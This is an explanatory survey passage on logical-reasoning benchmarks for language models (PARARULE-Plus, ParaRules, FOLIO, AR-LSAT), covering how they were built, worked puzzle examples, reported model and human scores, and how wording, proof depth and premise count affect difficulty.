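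PARARULE-Plus helped models with depth more than with human wording. Bao, Peng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on template English with and without the new data. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Training data | Test | Without PARARULE-Plus | With PARARULE-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates up to depth 2 | Depth-5 questions | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Templates up to depth 2 | Human paraphrases | 57.3 | 55.7 |
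| Templates up to depth 3 | Human paraphrases | 57.9 | 59.3 |
| Templates up to depth 5 | Human paraphrases | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| Templates up to depth 3 and human paraphrases | Human paraphrases | 96.2 | 97.0 |

When the training data had no human paraphrases, adding hundreds of thousands of template questions changed accuracy on human paraphrases by between −1.6 and 5.5 points. Adding human paraphrases to the depth-3 training data raised that accuracy by 38 points.

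Bao, Peng and colleagues use "PARARULES" for the whole RuleTaker collection, which is mostly template English, and call the human paraphrases "NatLang". A high "PARARULES" score in their paper therefore does not show that a model does well on ParaRules.

Scores on PARARULE-Plus also need caution because the form of each question reveals its answer. Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, found that every question with the answer True had the form "A is B", and every question with the answer False had the form "A is not B". A model can answer all of them by checking for the word "not", and small models trained on the original data easily reached 100%. The pattern probably arose because the generator produces questions only about things that the theory settles, never about unprovable statements. Lin and colleagues rewrote some of the rules to break the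 link between form and answer.

Young and colleagues adapted the PARARULE-Plus generator to a different task, in which a model must supply the one missing fact that would explain an observation. A model trained on rules with fixed wording scored 100% on a test with the same wording and 37.7% on a test with varied wording. A model trained on varied wording scored 100% on both.

That drop may be due more to changes in the order of the conditions than to the varied wording. Each rule had three conditions, one of which was missing from the facts, and the rewording program also shuffled the conditions. A model that had learned to name the condition in a fixed position would get about a third of the shuffled questions right, which is close to the observed score.

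### Rewording with the logic held fixed

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, ran the kind of paired comparison that ParaRules lacks. They took problems from six benchmarks, including FOLIO, and reworded them by hand while keeping the logic the same, with at most two changes per problem. GPT-4 translated each version into formulas, and a solver did the deduction. The average drop in accuracy depended on the type of change:

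| Type of change | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replacing a name or noun with a pronoun or an indirect description | about 27 points |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | about 22 points |
| Changing a word's part of speech | about 13 points |
| Changing the sentence structure, such as active to passive | about 11 points |

Most of the failures came from what Li and colleagues call *symbol drift*, in which the model translates one concept into two different symbols. Suppose all students have a library card and Ana is a pupil. If the model writes Student(x) in the rule and Pupil(ana) in the fact, the solver can't apply the rule because it treats the two symbols as unrelated. This may explain why LAMBADA was unaffected by new vocabulary. Replacing a word everywhere leaves the links between sentences intact, while using a synonym in only some places can break them. The methods and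 models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

ParaRules hardly tests for symbol drift, because its attribute words stay the same. A solver-assisted method could do well on it and still fail when a text uses synonyms. The drops that Li and colleagues measured may be smaller for a model that reasons in words, since it doesn't need a fixed set of symbols. Current models may also translate more consistently than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

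To test this on a larger scale, Li and colleagues built SoLT, a set of automatically reworded problems. Their program finds expressions that occur at least twice in a problem and collects alternatives from dictionaries of synonyms and paraphrases, or from a language model. It uses a similarity score to discard sentences whose meaning seems to have shifted. A language model then picks the combination with the most varied wording.

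They also checked the rewordings more thoroughly than Clark and colleagues checked ParaRules. Annotators rated whether each reworded problem was clear and kept the original meaning, reasoning and answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means minor flaws, the average was 4.9 for ProofWriter and 4.5 for FOLIO. Some of the measured drop on FOLIO could therefore come from imperfect rewordings.

Li and colleagues reduced symbol drift by having the model keep a table while it translates. The table lists the expressions that refer to the same concept and the one symbol to use for all of them. This improved accuracy across the models and tasks they tried.

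## What does FOLIO test?

FOLIO tests whether a model can reason deductively from short texts that people wrote, mostly about real-world topics. Han and colleagues released it in 2022 and published a revised account in 2024. The dataset has 487 *stories*, or sets of about five premises, and most stories come with several conclusions. The model labels each conclusion True, False or Unknown under the open-world assumption.

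The annotators' logical formulas also supply the data for a second task, in which the model translates the English into logic.

### Tom, Joey and the wild turkeys

One story has these premises, slightly shortened:

1. Wild turkeys come in six types: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated.
2. Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey.
3. Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey.
4. Tom is not a Gould's, Merriam's or Rio Grande wild turkey.
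5. Tom is a wild turkey.

"Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. Tom must belong to one of the six types, and the premises rule out the other five. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False, because it contradicts the second premise. In logic, the first premise becomes

∀x (WildTurkey(x) → Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x)),

where ∨ means "or". ProofWriter has no "or" rules of this kind.

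The third conclusion, "Joey is a wild turkey", is labeled Unknown. No premise mentions Joey. The first premise specifies what type he would be if he were a wild turkey, but it doesn't establish that he is one. All five premises can be true whether Joey is a wild turkey or a dog.

### Two ways of writing a story

The turkey story belongs to WikiLogic, the part of FOLIO that annotators wrote from scratch on topics from Wikipedia articles. The other part, HybLogic, is built from *syllogisms*, short arguments such as "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P". Han and colleagues chained several syllogisms into each template, and annotators replaced the letters with real content.

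In one HybLogic story, all employees who are good at time management are efficient, all efficient employees perform better than others, and all who perform better have more opportunities for promotion. James does not have more opportunities, so he does not perform better than others, is not efficient, and is not good at time management. "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is therefore False. Whether he exercises every week is Unknown, because the only other premise, that some good time managers don't exercise every week, doesn't settle it.

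ProofWriter's labels ignore backward reasoning of this kind, so by its method nothing would follow about James's time management.

WikiLogic stories tend to need fewer steps but can still be tricky. In one, the premises are that moths are not butterflies, that butterflies have thin antennae and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The conclusion that *Cerura vinula* lacks thin antennae is labeled Unknown, because the premises leave open whether insects other than butterflies have them. GPT-4 answered True. It may have made a faulty deduction or used information about real moths from its training.

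### How the annotators worked

The writers were college and graduate students and senior researchers. All spoke English at a native or near-native level and had studied first-order logic, in a course or on their own. Specialists in language processing then reviewed the English, and specialists in logic reviewed the formulas.

The annotators tried to keep the premises true, or at least reasonable, in the real world. They rewrote claims that conflicted with established facts and sometimes narrowed a generalization. "All science fiction that Dan knows comes from an imaginative process" is easier to defend than the same claim about all science fiction. Realistic premises make the stories more natural than ProofWriter's stories about rabbits and eagles, but a model can sometimes guess the answer from general knowledge.

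In FOLIO, "either A or B" always means one or the other but not both, so a reader who takes it to allow both will get some questions wrong without making a mistake in deduction. For the inclusive sense, annotators could write "A or B, or both", but they often left out "or both" where it sounded unnatural. The model then has to infer the intended sense from context.

The formulas simplify the English by leaving out tense and plurals. They split a word's meaning into parts only where the story needs it, so "John is a bachelor" becomes Bachelor(John), with no separate symbol for being unmarried. FOLIO also excludes modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary, and temporal logic, which deals with before and after.

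To check the labels, Han and colleagues wrote a program that converts the formulas into input for a small inference engine from a Stanford course, which then determines whether each conclusion is True, False or Unknown. Later audits still found errors in both formulas and labels.

### Is FOLIO more varied than ProofWriter?

FOLIO uses 4,351 distinct words, 43 times as many as ProofWriter's 101. Its logical variety is also greater, but by much less. Han and colleagues counted 76 distinct formula shapes in FOLIO and 48 in ProofWriter, ignoring the particular names and predicates. For example, "All moths emerge from cocoons" and "All efficient employees perform better" can share the shape ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)).

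WikiLogic has 53 shapes and HybLogic has 33, and only ten occur in both, so the two parts of FOLIO use considerably different kinds of sentence. These counts describe single sentences and don't measure how a story combines them, which is where HybLogic is more demanding.

### The first results

In the 2022 version of the paper, Han and colleagues found that GPT-3 did only slightly better than random guessing on a subset of FOLIO. The revised version added newer models. The correct answer is True for 87 of its 226 test questions, False for 78 and Unknown for 61, so always answering True would score 38.5%.

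GPT-4 scored 64.2% when given eight worked examples. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in words before answering, raised this to 68.9%, and the best solver-assisted method reached 78.1%. Flan-T5-Large, a much smaller model trained on FOLIO, scored 65.9%, slightly above GPT-4 without chain-of-thought. All of these results are from models of 2024 or earlier.

The two parts of FOLIO gave very different results. Here are the accuracies in percent:

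| Model and method | WikiLogic | HybLogic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answering directly after eight examples | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4, answering directly after eight examples | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on FOLIO | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 translating, inference engine deducing | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 translating, inference engine deducing | 59.1 | 67.9 |

GPT-4 scored 22 points lower on HybLogic than on WikiLogic. Han and colleagues suggest two reasons: HybLogic's logic is more complex, and GPT-4's training data may have included texts similar to the WikiLogic stories. The translation results support the first reason. When GPT-4 only had to translate and the engine did the deduction, HybLogic was easier than WikiLogic. HybLogic's individual sentences are simpler to translate, so GPT-4 probably had trouble chaining them together.

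RoBERTa scored slightly higher on HybLogic. Han and colleagues suggest that it learned some of the template patterns during training. That is plausible, but the gap is under three points and, judging from the overall scores, each part had only about 113 test questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's gap is too large to dismiss as chance, although questions about the same story are not fully independent.

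Other evidence points to long deductions as GPT-4's main weakness. It did much better on questions with a reasoning depth of 0 to 3 than on questions with a depth of 4 to 7. Han and colleagues examined its wrong answers by hand. In about 65% of them, GPT-4 had failed to build a correct chain of reasoning for a complex problem, and in 25% it had made an invalid step. Complicated sentences and shortcuts based on common sense accounted for about 5% each.

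Replacing the English with the annotators' formulas hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, which was 64.0% with the formulas alone and 65.2% with both the formulas and the English. If the English had been the main obstacle, the formulas should have helped more.

FOLIO doesn't include written proofs, so a model may reach the correct label through bad reasoning. Han, Yu and colleagues added human-written proofs of up to 20 steps in *P-FOLIO*. Researchers can use these proofs to check a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

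### How well do people do?

Han and colleagues also had two groups of native English speakers answer the test questions. The experts, computer science college students who knew first-order logic, scored 95.98%. The non-experts were high school or community college students who had not taken the SAT, the American college admission test. They scored 61.82%, slightly below GPT-4.

The 34-point gap between experts and non-experts doesn't isolate the effect of logical training, because the groups also differed in general education. The experts' background was also similar to the question writers'. They would have known that "some" doesn't rule out "all", and that lacking a proof doesn't make a conclusion false. Some of the non-experts' errors may come from unfamiliarity with such conventions rather than an inability to reason.

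The 95.98% measures how often these experts agreed with the answer key. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, so the figure is also not an upper limit for models.

### The translation task

In the translation task, the model receives a story in English and writes a formula for each premise and conclusion. Han and colleagues scored the output in two ways. *Syntactic validity* is the share of stories in which every formula is well formed. *Execution accuracy* is the share of conclusions that get the right label when the inference engine runs on the model's formulas.

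GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reached about 93% on syntactic validity, meaning that the engine could read most of the formulas they wrote. But those formulas often led to the wrong answer. Without worked examples, execution accuracy was 50.4% for GPT-3.5 and 51.7% for GPT-4. With examples, GPT-4 reached about 64%.

Execution accuracy is a loose measure of translation because wrong formulas can still give the right label. Suppose a model reverses the first premise about turkeys, so that anything of those six types is a wild turkey. The engine can no longer prove that Tom is Ocellated, so it labels that conclusion incorrectly. But "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is still False and "Joey is a wild turkey" is still Unknown, so the model gets two of the three labels right despite mistranslating the most important premise. Even formulas that neither prove nor disprove any conclusion would give Unknown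 every time, which is correct for 27% of the test questions.

A faithful translation can also be marked wrong when a story omits an obvious fact, as with Harry and his book. The story about James never states that he is an employee, so if a model makes being an employee a condition in each rule, "James exercises every week and is good at time management" becomes Unknown instead of False.

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, also call execution accuracy "a poor proxy for translation quality", because one mistranslated sentence can make a deduction fail, and the score is then the same as if every sentence were wrong. Han and colleagues had left a more reliable measure to future work.

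The obvious alternative is to compare each formula with the annotators' version, but similar-looking formulas can differ greatly in meaning. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, use the FOLIO premise "Holding companies hold several companies". Its reference formula is

∀x (HC(x) → ∃y (C(y) ∧ H(x, y))),

where HC means "is a holding company", C means "is a company", H means "holds", and ∃y means "there is a y". The formula says that every holding company holds at least one company, which is already a little weaker than "several". Now suppose a model writes "for all" in place of "there is" and adjusts the connective to match. The result says that every holding company holds every company. Smatch++, a measure that compares formulas as graphs, gives this translation 0.94 out of 1.

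Suo and Emami's own measure uses a theorem prover to test the translation. It produces some statements that should follow from a correct translation and others that should not, then checks each one. The faulty formula passes every test of the first kind but fails two of the four tests of the second kind, and scores 0.67. The failed tests also help identify what went wrong.

Another difficulty is that two correct translations may use different symbols. "Every student passed some exam" can be translated with separate predicates for students, exams and passing, or with "passed some exam" as a single predicate. A solver can't compare the two formulas directly, so Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, recommend giving the model a list of symbols with their meanings and checking whether its formula is logically equivalent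 to the reference.

Newer models do fairly well under these conditions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* cites a result of about 80% for OpenAI's o3-mini on single sentences from FOLIO's training set. In the paper's own tests on corrected validation data, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, scored 74.2%. Those tests were stricter in one respect, because they scored all the premises of a story as one item, so a single wrong sentence made the whole item wrong. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 64% execution accuracy, since the newer models received the symbols in advance and had to match a reference formula.

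### Versions, splits and the missing test set

The FOLIO paper gives two totals for the number of questions, 1,430 and 1,435. The first matches the revised split into 1,001 training, 203 validation and 226 test questions. The second probably comes from an earlier version, whose public validation set had 204 questions. All questions about a story are in the same set, so a model never trains on a story that appears in the test.

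The main public releases of FOLIO do not include the test set. On GitHub, Han and colleagues provide the training and validation sets of the original version, v0.0, and describe the test set as "unreleased". They also link to a newer, corrected version on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, where the discussion page has an open request titled "Test Dataset?". A third-party copy also has only training and validation files, labelled v2.

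| Set | Questions | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Training, revised version | 1,001 | Yes |
| Validation, original version (v0.0) | 204 | Yes |
| Validation, revised version | 203 | Yes |
| Test, revised version | 226 | Not in the GitHub or Hugging Face releases |

Most outside researchers have therefore had to use the validation set, and some call it the test set. Pan and colleagues, for example, describe their 204 FOLIO questions as the full test set. You can usually tell which set was used from the number of questions, since the validation set has 203 or 204 and the original authors' test set has 226. *FOL2NS* (2026), which trains models to turn formulas into English, correctly describes its 203 questions as validation data.

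Olausson and colleagues removed 22 questions with errors from the 204 in the validation set, leaving 182. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* counts 275 validation items, made up of 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. It also released a corrected version of this set, so a recent score on "FOLIO validation" may be based on original, revised or corrected data.

These differences matter when comparing scores. Using chain-of-thought and a majority vote over several attempts, GPT-4 scored 69.5% on the private test set in the FOLIO paper and 75.3% on the 182 questions used by Olausson and colleagues. The gap of about six points isn't due only to the choice of questions, because the prompts also differed, but it is large enough that a score from one set shouldn't be the baseline for a method tested on the other.

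## What does AR-LSAT test?

AR-LSAT tests whether a model can work out which arrangements of people or things satisfy a set of rules. Its questions come from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. Until 2024 the exam had an analytical reasoning section, commonly known as "logic games". Each game has a short passage describing a situation and its rules, followed by several multiple-choice questions.

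Unlike the other three benchmarks, AR-LSAT uses questions that exam writers designed for people. As early as 2004, Lev, MacCartney and colleagues gave this as a reason to use such puzzles in research. They argued in *Solving Logic Puzzles* that a test with an independent purpose is a more realistic check on a language system than one researchers build specifically for it.

### From exam papers to a dataset

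Zhong and colleagues took their questions from nearly 90 exams held between 1991 and 2016. Each exam had 101 questions, of which 24 were about logic games. They kept only the questions with five options, which left 2,046, and split these into 1,585 for training, 231 for validation and 230 for testing. The average passage has about 100 words, and the average question has about 19.

*From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports 2,091 questions. It keeps the few questions that had only four options, with one of the wrong options repeated to make a fifth. The totals show that all 45 extra questions are in the training set, so the test set is the same size in both papers.

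Those 2,091 questions are based on 360 passages. The 230 test questions share 40 passages, or nearly six questions per passage. No passage appears in more than one of the three sets.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical Reasoning of Text*, the published version of the AR-LSAT paper, divide the games into three types:

- **Ordering games (42.5%)** put participants in a sequence. In one, five students perform in a recital. Ginny plays before Fernando, Kevin plays before both Hakim and Juanita, and Hakim plays immediately before or after Fernando. Ten of the 120 possible orders satisfy these rules.
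- **Grouping games (38.75%)** separate participants into groups, as in the puzzle about directors and committees.
- **Assignment games (18.75%)** give each participant some characteristic, such as a working day. In one, five cashiers each work alone on one weekday. Adams works on Tuesday or Thursday, Bates never works on Monday or Wednesday, Cox works on Friday, and Drake and Edwards don't work on consecutive days.

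The last rule about the cashiers is a distractor. Adams and Bates must take Tuesday and Thursday in some order, which leaves Monday and Wednesday for Drake and Edwards, and those days are not consecutive.

Some games fit more than one type. The cashier puzzle could equally be an ordering game, since the days form a sequence. Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, used labels from test-preparation websites, which have several hybrid types and a separate "In-and-Out" type for games with only two possible places. The committee puzzle would be an In-and-Out game under that scheme. Scores by game type are therefore comparable only between papers that sort the games the same way.

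### The committee puzzle in full

These are the five rules of the committee puzzle, in which seven directors, A to G, each serve on committee X or committee Y:

1. If A is on X, B is on Y.
2. If C is on X, D and E are on Y.
3. F and G are on different committees.
4. A and E are on different committees.
5. If G is on X, so is B.

The question adds that D and F are both on X, and asks which option could be true.

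Rule 2 then keeps C off X, and rule 3 puts G on Y. Trying A on each committee in turn gives three legal arrangements:

| Arrangement | Committee X | Committee Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, F | B, C, E, G |
| 2 | B, D, E, F | A, C, G |
| 3 | D, E, F | A, B, C, G |

Only one of the five options fits any of them:

| Option | Could it be true? |
|---|---|
| A and C are both on X | No. With D on X, rule 2 keeps C off X |
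| A and E are both on Y | No. Rule 4 separates them |
| B and G are both on X | No. With F on X, rule 3 puts G on Y |
| C and E are both on Y | Yes, in arrangement 1 |
| G and E are both on X | No. With F on X, rule 3 puts G on Y |

The forward inference that generates ProofWriter's answers would make little progress on this game. D and F being on X doesn't meet the condition of any if–then rule, and placing C requires using rule 2 backwards, concluding that its condition is false because its consequence is false. The solution then depends on supposing that A is on X and working out what follows. Zhong and colleagues likewise note that forward chaining works poorly on these games because it needs to start from known placements, and most are unknown.

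This question also has a shortcut. Once D and F are in place, each wrong option conflicts with a single rule, so a candidate can eliminate all four without completing an arrangement. Other questions about the same rules take more work.

### One arrangement, all of them, or the whole set

An option "could be true" if it holds in at least one legal arrangement, and "must be true" if it holds in all of them. Some questions reverse the task with "except", so if four options could be true, the answer is the one that can't.

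Lev and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that an option must be true, and a *model builder*, which searches for an arrangement that satisfies given formulas, to show that an option could be true. The model builder can also settle a "must be true" question by elimination. If it finds, for each of four options, a legal arrangement in which that option is false, the fifth must be the answer, because every question has exactly one correct option.

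Malik also distinguishes *local* questions, which add a condition, from *global* ones, which depend only on the passage. The question about D and F is local. Without its extra condition, nine of the 128 possible arrangements satisfy the rules, and no director is on the same committee in all nine. Some statements still hold in all of them. For example, if C is on X, then B is on Y, because rule 2 puts E on Y, rule 4 then puts A on X, and rule 1 then puts B on Y.

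A *substitution question* asks which new rule would have the same effect as one of the old ones. Suppose the task is to replace rule 5, "If G is on X, so is B". Consider two candidates:

- **"If B is on Y, F is on X."** This works. Rule 5 implies that if B is on Y, G is on Y too, and by rule 3 that is the same as F being on X. The same nine arrangements remain legal.
- **"If G is on X, A is on Y."** This fails, although it is true in all nine original arrangements. It is weaker than rule 5 and allows two more arrangements, in which G is on X and B is on Y.

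A model that only checks whether each candidate rule follows from the original rules would accept both. To answer correctly, it must also check that the new rule doesn't allow any arrangement that the old one excluded, which means comparing two whole sets of arrangements. The conclusions in ProofWriter and FOLIO never require this comparison.

### What the passage leaves unsaid

A solver can search the arrangements only after a person or program has translated the passage into exact constraints, and some of those constraints are not in the text. The committee puzzle works only if each director serves on exactly one committee. If D could serve on both, D would still be on X, as the question requires, but C could be on X too, because rule 2 only requires D to be on Y. "A and C are both on X" would then be possible, and the question would have two correct answers.

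Lev and colleagues measured the effect of leaving a commonsense fact unstated in a puzzle about an art gallery. Six sculptures, C to H, go into three rooms, with one to three sculptures in each. C and E can't share a room, D and G must share one, and if E and F are together, no other sculpture can join them. The puzzle leaves out the rule that a sculpture can't be in two rooms at once, because any reader knows it.

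For a program, each of the six sculptures either is or isn't in each of the three rooms. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, or 2¹⁸ combinations before any rules apply:

| Constraints in use | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| None | 262,144 |
| Stated rules only | 2,916 |
| One room per sculpture only | 729 |
| Both | 78 |

The only unstated rule, that each sculpture goes in only one room, excludes more arrangements than all the stated rules together. In one question, D is in room 3, E and F are in room 1, and the task is to choose the statement that may be true. The right answer is that room 3 holds no more than two sculptures. Without the one-room rule, two other options would also be possible, that room 2 holds three sculptures and that G is in room 2.

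Readers also assume that the list of rules is complete. In one of Malik's examples, a publisher schedules six cookbooks, K to P, for fall or spring. No rule mentions L, so it can appear in either season, and the correct option, "L and O", depends on this. Filling other gaps requires everyday knowledge. Zhong and colleagues mention a puzzle with performances at 9:00 A.M. and 2:00 P.M. and a rule about the morning. A program can't apply that rule until it has sorted the times into morning and afternoon.

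The exam format can help catch such omissions because every question has exactly one correct answer, so a translation that makes two options correct must contain a mistake. Lev and colleagues proposed finding missing constraints by searching for unstated rules that would leave each question with one answer. The open-world labels of FOLIO and ProofWriter don't allow a comparable check, because a missing premise often makes the answer Unknown, which is a valid label.

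### ARM and the results of 2021

In 2021, standard language models could hardly do the task at all. Zhong and colleagues trained several on the AR-LSAT training questions, and the best scored 23.1% on the test, where guessing would score 20%. Their own system, the Analytical Reasoning Machine (ARM), did better by separating the translation from the search:

1. It finds the participants and positions in the opening sentence, then treats the other sentences as facts or rules.
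2. It turns each rule into one or more of roughly 20 types of constraint, mainly by looking for trigger words. "Earlier", for example, indicates that one participant comes before another. A RoBERTa model suggests a constraint type for sentences that the trigger words don't cover.
3. It builds arrangements one rule at a time and discards those that break the rule.
4. It compares the options with the surviving arrangements and picks the best match.

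In the committee puzzle, step 3 starts with D and F on X. Rule 1 involves A and B and allows three of their four possible placements. Rule 2 adds C and E, which makes 12 combinations, and allows six of them. Rule 3 adds G and again leaves six. Rule 4 reduces these to three, and rule 5 removes none.

Wang and colleagues then tried two further systems. CGAR represents the participants, positions and rules as a graph and trains a network to reason over it. NSAR trains a language model to translate the rules into small programs, which a separate program then runs. Neither matched ARM. These are the test results in percent:

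| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 |
| BERT | 21.4 |
| XLNet | 22.5 |
| ALBERT | 23.0 |
| RoBERTa | 23.1 |
| NSAR | 24.8 |
| CGAR | 24.9 |
| ARM | 30.9 |

ARM answered 71 of the 230 questions correctly, 10.9 points above guessing. As with ProofWriter, the questions are not independent, because they share passages. If they were independent, the standard error for a system that guesses would be about 2.6 points, and ARM's lead would be very unlikely to come from luck. In the extreme case, where a system gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, the test would have only 40 independent items and the standard error would be about 6.3 points. The actual standard error is between these two figures. ARM also led on the validation set, with 34.2% against 24.4% for the best standard model, so its advantage was probably real. The differences among the standard models are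 too small to mean much.

Most of ARM's difficulty was with language. A computer can easily search a few hundred arrangements, but the result is unreliable if a rule is missing or wrong. When Zhong and colleagues examined 50 of ARM's errors, the most common cause was a rule too complex for its constraint types, such as "Each crew member does at least one task during the installation". Others came from failing to identify the participants or positions. NSAR also had trouble with language. When it translated a whole puzzle at once, its output never exactly matched the human annotation, and even sentence by sentence it matched only 16.2% of the time. Exact matching can miss correct translations, since two different programs can mean the same thing, but NSAR's final score suggests that many of its translations were faulty.

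Larger models didn't solve the problem immediately. In 2024, Malik tested GPT-4 with chain-of-thought on 413 logic-game questions from 18 freely available exams, and it scored 33%, close to ARM's result on a different set of questions. GPT-4 reached 70% on 43 questions from In-and-Out games, but it was allowed to reflect on its errors and try again.

### What the human score can support

Zhong and colleagues also gave nearly 100 of the questions to ten undergraduates studying literature, commerce or law. The students averaged 59.7%, which gives a rough idea of how hard the puzzles are for students like them. This is good evidence that college students can do these puzzles far better than chance, and that the models of 2021 could not.

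The ten students' average is a poor measure of what people can achieve. Serious candidates often prepare for the LSAT for months, and logic games reward practice because the same few types recur. Zhong and colleagues don't report how much the students' scores varied, and the students weren't given the full test set used for the models. A model that scores 65% has therefore beaten the average of a small group of students, and any claim that this is "human level" should specify which humans. The choice makes a large difference on FOLIO, where non-experts scored about 62% and experts about 96%.

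Other human scores for these questions are even less reliable. *AGIEval* (2023), a collection of exam questions for testing language models, includes 230 AR-LSAT questions under the name "LSAT-AR". It gives average and top human scores for them, but it estimated these by rescaling candidates' results on the whole exam, most of which is not logic games. Wang and colleagues give 58.0% as the median candidate's score on the whole exam. This is close to the undergraduates' 59.7%, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

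### Why the exam dropped logic games

The exam no longer contains any logic games. In *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the exam, traces the change to its 2019 legal settlement with two blind people, who had argued that the section put blind candidates at a disadvantage because they couldn't draw or use diagrams to solve the puzzles. LSAC notes that not all blind candidates shared this concern, but it agreed to look for other ways of testing the same skills. According to the State of Michigan, the settlement gave it four years to do so.

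LSAC announced its decision in October 2023, as Sawicki reported in *LSAT Eliminates 'Logic Games,' Resolving 2019 Settlement* (2023). Logic games last appeared in June 2024, and a second Logical Reasoning section replaced them that August. Despite the similar name, Logical Reasoning is a different kind of test, in which candidates analyze short arguments and, for example, identify an assumption that an argument needs.

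LSAC defends the replacement with data from 218,243 test sessions. The average score was 150.82 with logic games and 150.83 without them, and most individual scores changed by a point or less. This supports LSAC's claim that the change would hardly affect candidates' results. It doesn't show that the two sections test the same ability, because both totals include the same three other sections, which would keep the totals close even if the abilities differed.

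Because of this change, a model's score on a newer LSAT gives no direct evidence of how well it would do on AR-LSAT. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, correctly answered all 77 questions of the April 2025 exam. Of those, 50 tested logical reasoning, 27 tested reading comprehension and none were logic games.

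Researchers still use older questions. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, uses LSAT questions from *AGIEval* to test whether a training method carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But the exam no longer supplies new logic games, and the old ones have been public, with their answers, for years, so researchers who want puzzles that no model has seen must now write their own.

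## Do more premises make a problem harder?

Problems with more premises are often harder, but usually because something else increases too, such as the number of distractors, the proof depth, or the size of the *search*, meaning the number of possibilities to try before finding the answer. These quantities can vary separately. The theory about Bob has 14 premises. For the conclusion that Bob is green, 11 of them are distractors and the proof depth is 2, and the search is trivial because the solver never has to undo a rule it has applied. The committee puzzle has only seven premises, including the two that the question adds, but solving it requires trying director A on each committee in turn.

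An experiment can't vary the numbers of premises, proof steps and distractors independently, because every premise is either needed for the proof or a distractor. *Certify What You Plant* (2026), a study of training data for reasoning, compares problems that need 1–3, 4–7, and 8 or more steps, with the same number of premises in each group, so the problems with fewer steps contain more distractors.

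Questions with the answer Unknown don't fit this scheme, because they have no proof for a premise to belong to. To answer them properly, a model has to rule out every proof of the conclusion and of its negation.

### FOLIO is shorter but not always easier

Problems with more premises were not consistently harder for GPT-4 in 2023 tests by Olausson and colleagues. The ProofWriter questions in their samples had 18.8 premises on average, and the FOLIO questions had 5.3. Chain-of-thought did about equally well on both, scoring roughly 72% on ProofWriter and 75.3% on FOLIO. The solver-assisted method did far better on the longer ProofWriter problems, scoring 98.3% compared with 72.5% on FOLIO.

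The likely reason is that ProofWriter's sentences are much easier to translate. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 formalize problems, a solver could run 99.0% of the ProofWriter translations but only 79.9% of those for FOLIO. If every sentence in a benchmark had the same independent chance of causing a failure, and the problems were as long as those in the other study, these rates would imply about one faulty sentence in 2,000 for ProofWriter and one in 28 for FOLIO. The estimate is rough, partly because the two benchmarks used different solvers, but the gap is far too large for FOLIO's shorter problems to offset.

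The near-tie for chain-of-thought doesn't isolate the effect of premise count either. The ProofWriter problems were longer, but they were also unlike the eight worked examples in the prompt, which all came from FOLIO.

### What counts as one premise?

The premise count also depends on what is treated as a single premise. The printed ParaRules theory about Alan has seven premises if each description of a person counts as one, but about 13 if each fact does, because its three descriptions contain about nine facts.

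A single AR-LSAT sentence can contain even more. One example from Pan and colleagues is "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios". Suppose there are six technicians. The sentence then means that Xena repairs radios and that exactly three of the other five do. To express this using only simple "or" statements, one needs 16 of them:

- 1 statement that Xena repairs radios
- 10 statements that, in each possible trio of the other five, at least one person repairs radios
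- 5 statements that, in each possible group of four, at least one person does not

Comparing raw sentence counts across benchmarks therefore gives little idea of how much information a model has to handle.

### Depth hurts chain-of-thought more than solvers

Pan and colleagues took 300 questions from each of ProofWriter's five sets and compared their solver-assisted method with chain-of-thought. The solver-assisted method's lead grew with depth:

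| ProofWriter set | Maximum proof depth | Lead over chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0 | 7.1% |
| D1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| D2 | 2 | 12.7% |
| D3 | 3 | 20.0% |
| D5 | 5 | 39.4% |

The paper's text calls the fourth set "depth-4", although its questions go up to depth 3. It also doesn't specify whether the leads are percentage points or relative gains. The table doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because each set includes shallower questions and theories with deeper conclusions need more rules.

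Olausson and colleagues tested each proof depth separately, with 20 questions for each combination of depth and answer, so guessing would score one third at every depth. Without a solver, GPT-3.5 did better than chance at depth 0, but even with chain-of-thought it was no better than chance from depth 2 onward. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought stayed above chance at every depth, though its accuracy fell as the proofs got deeper. With a solver, both models were close to perfect at every depth.

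With a solver, accuracy drops less as proofs get longer because the model only has to translate each sentence separately into a formula. "Big people are rough" becomes the same formula whether it is the only step in the proof, the last of five, or not used at all. The solver then chains the formulas together, and five steps are no harder for it than one.

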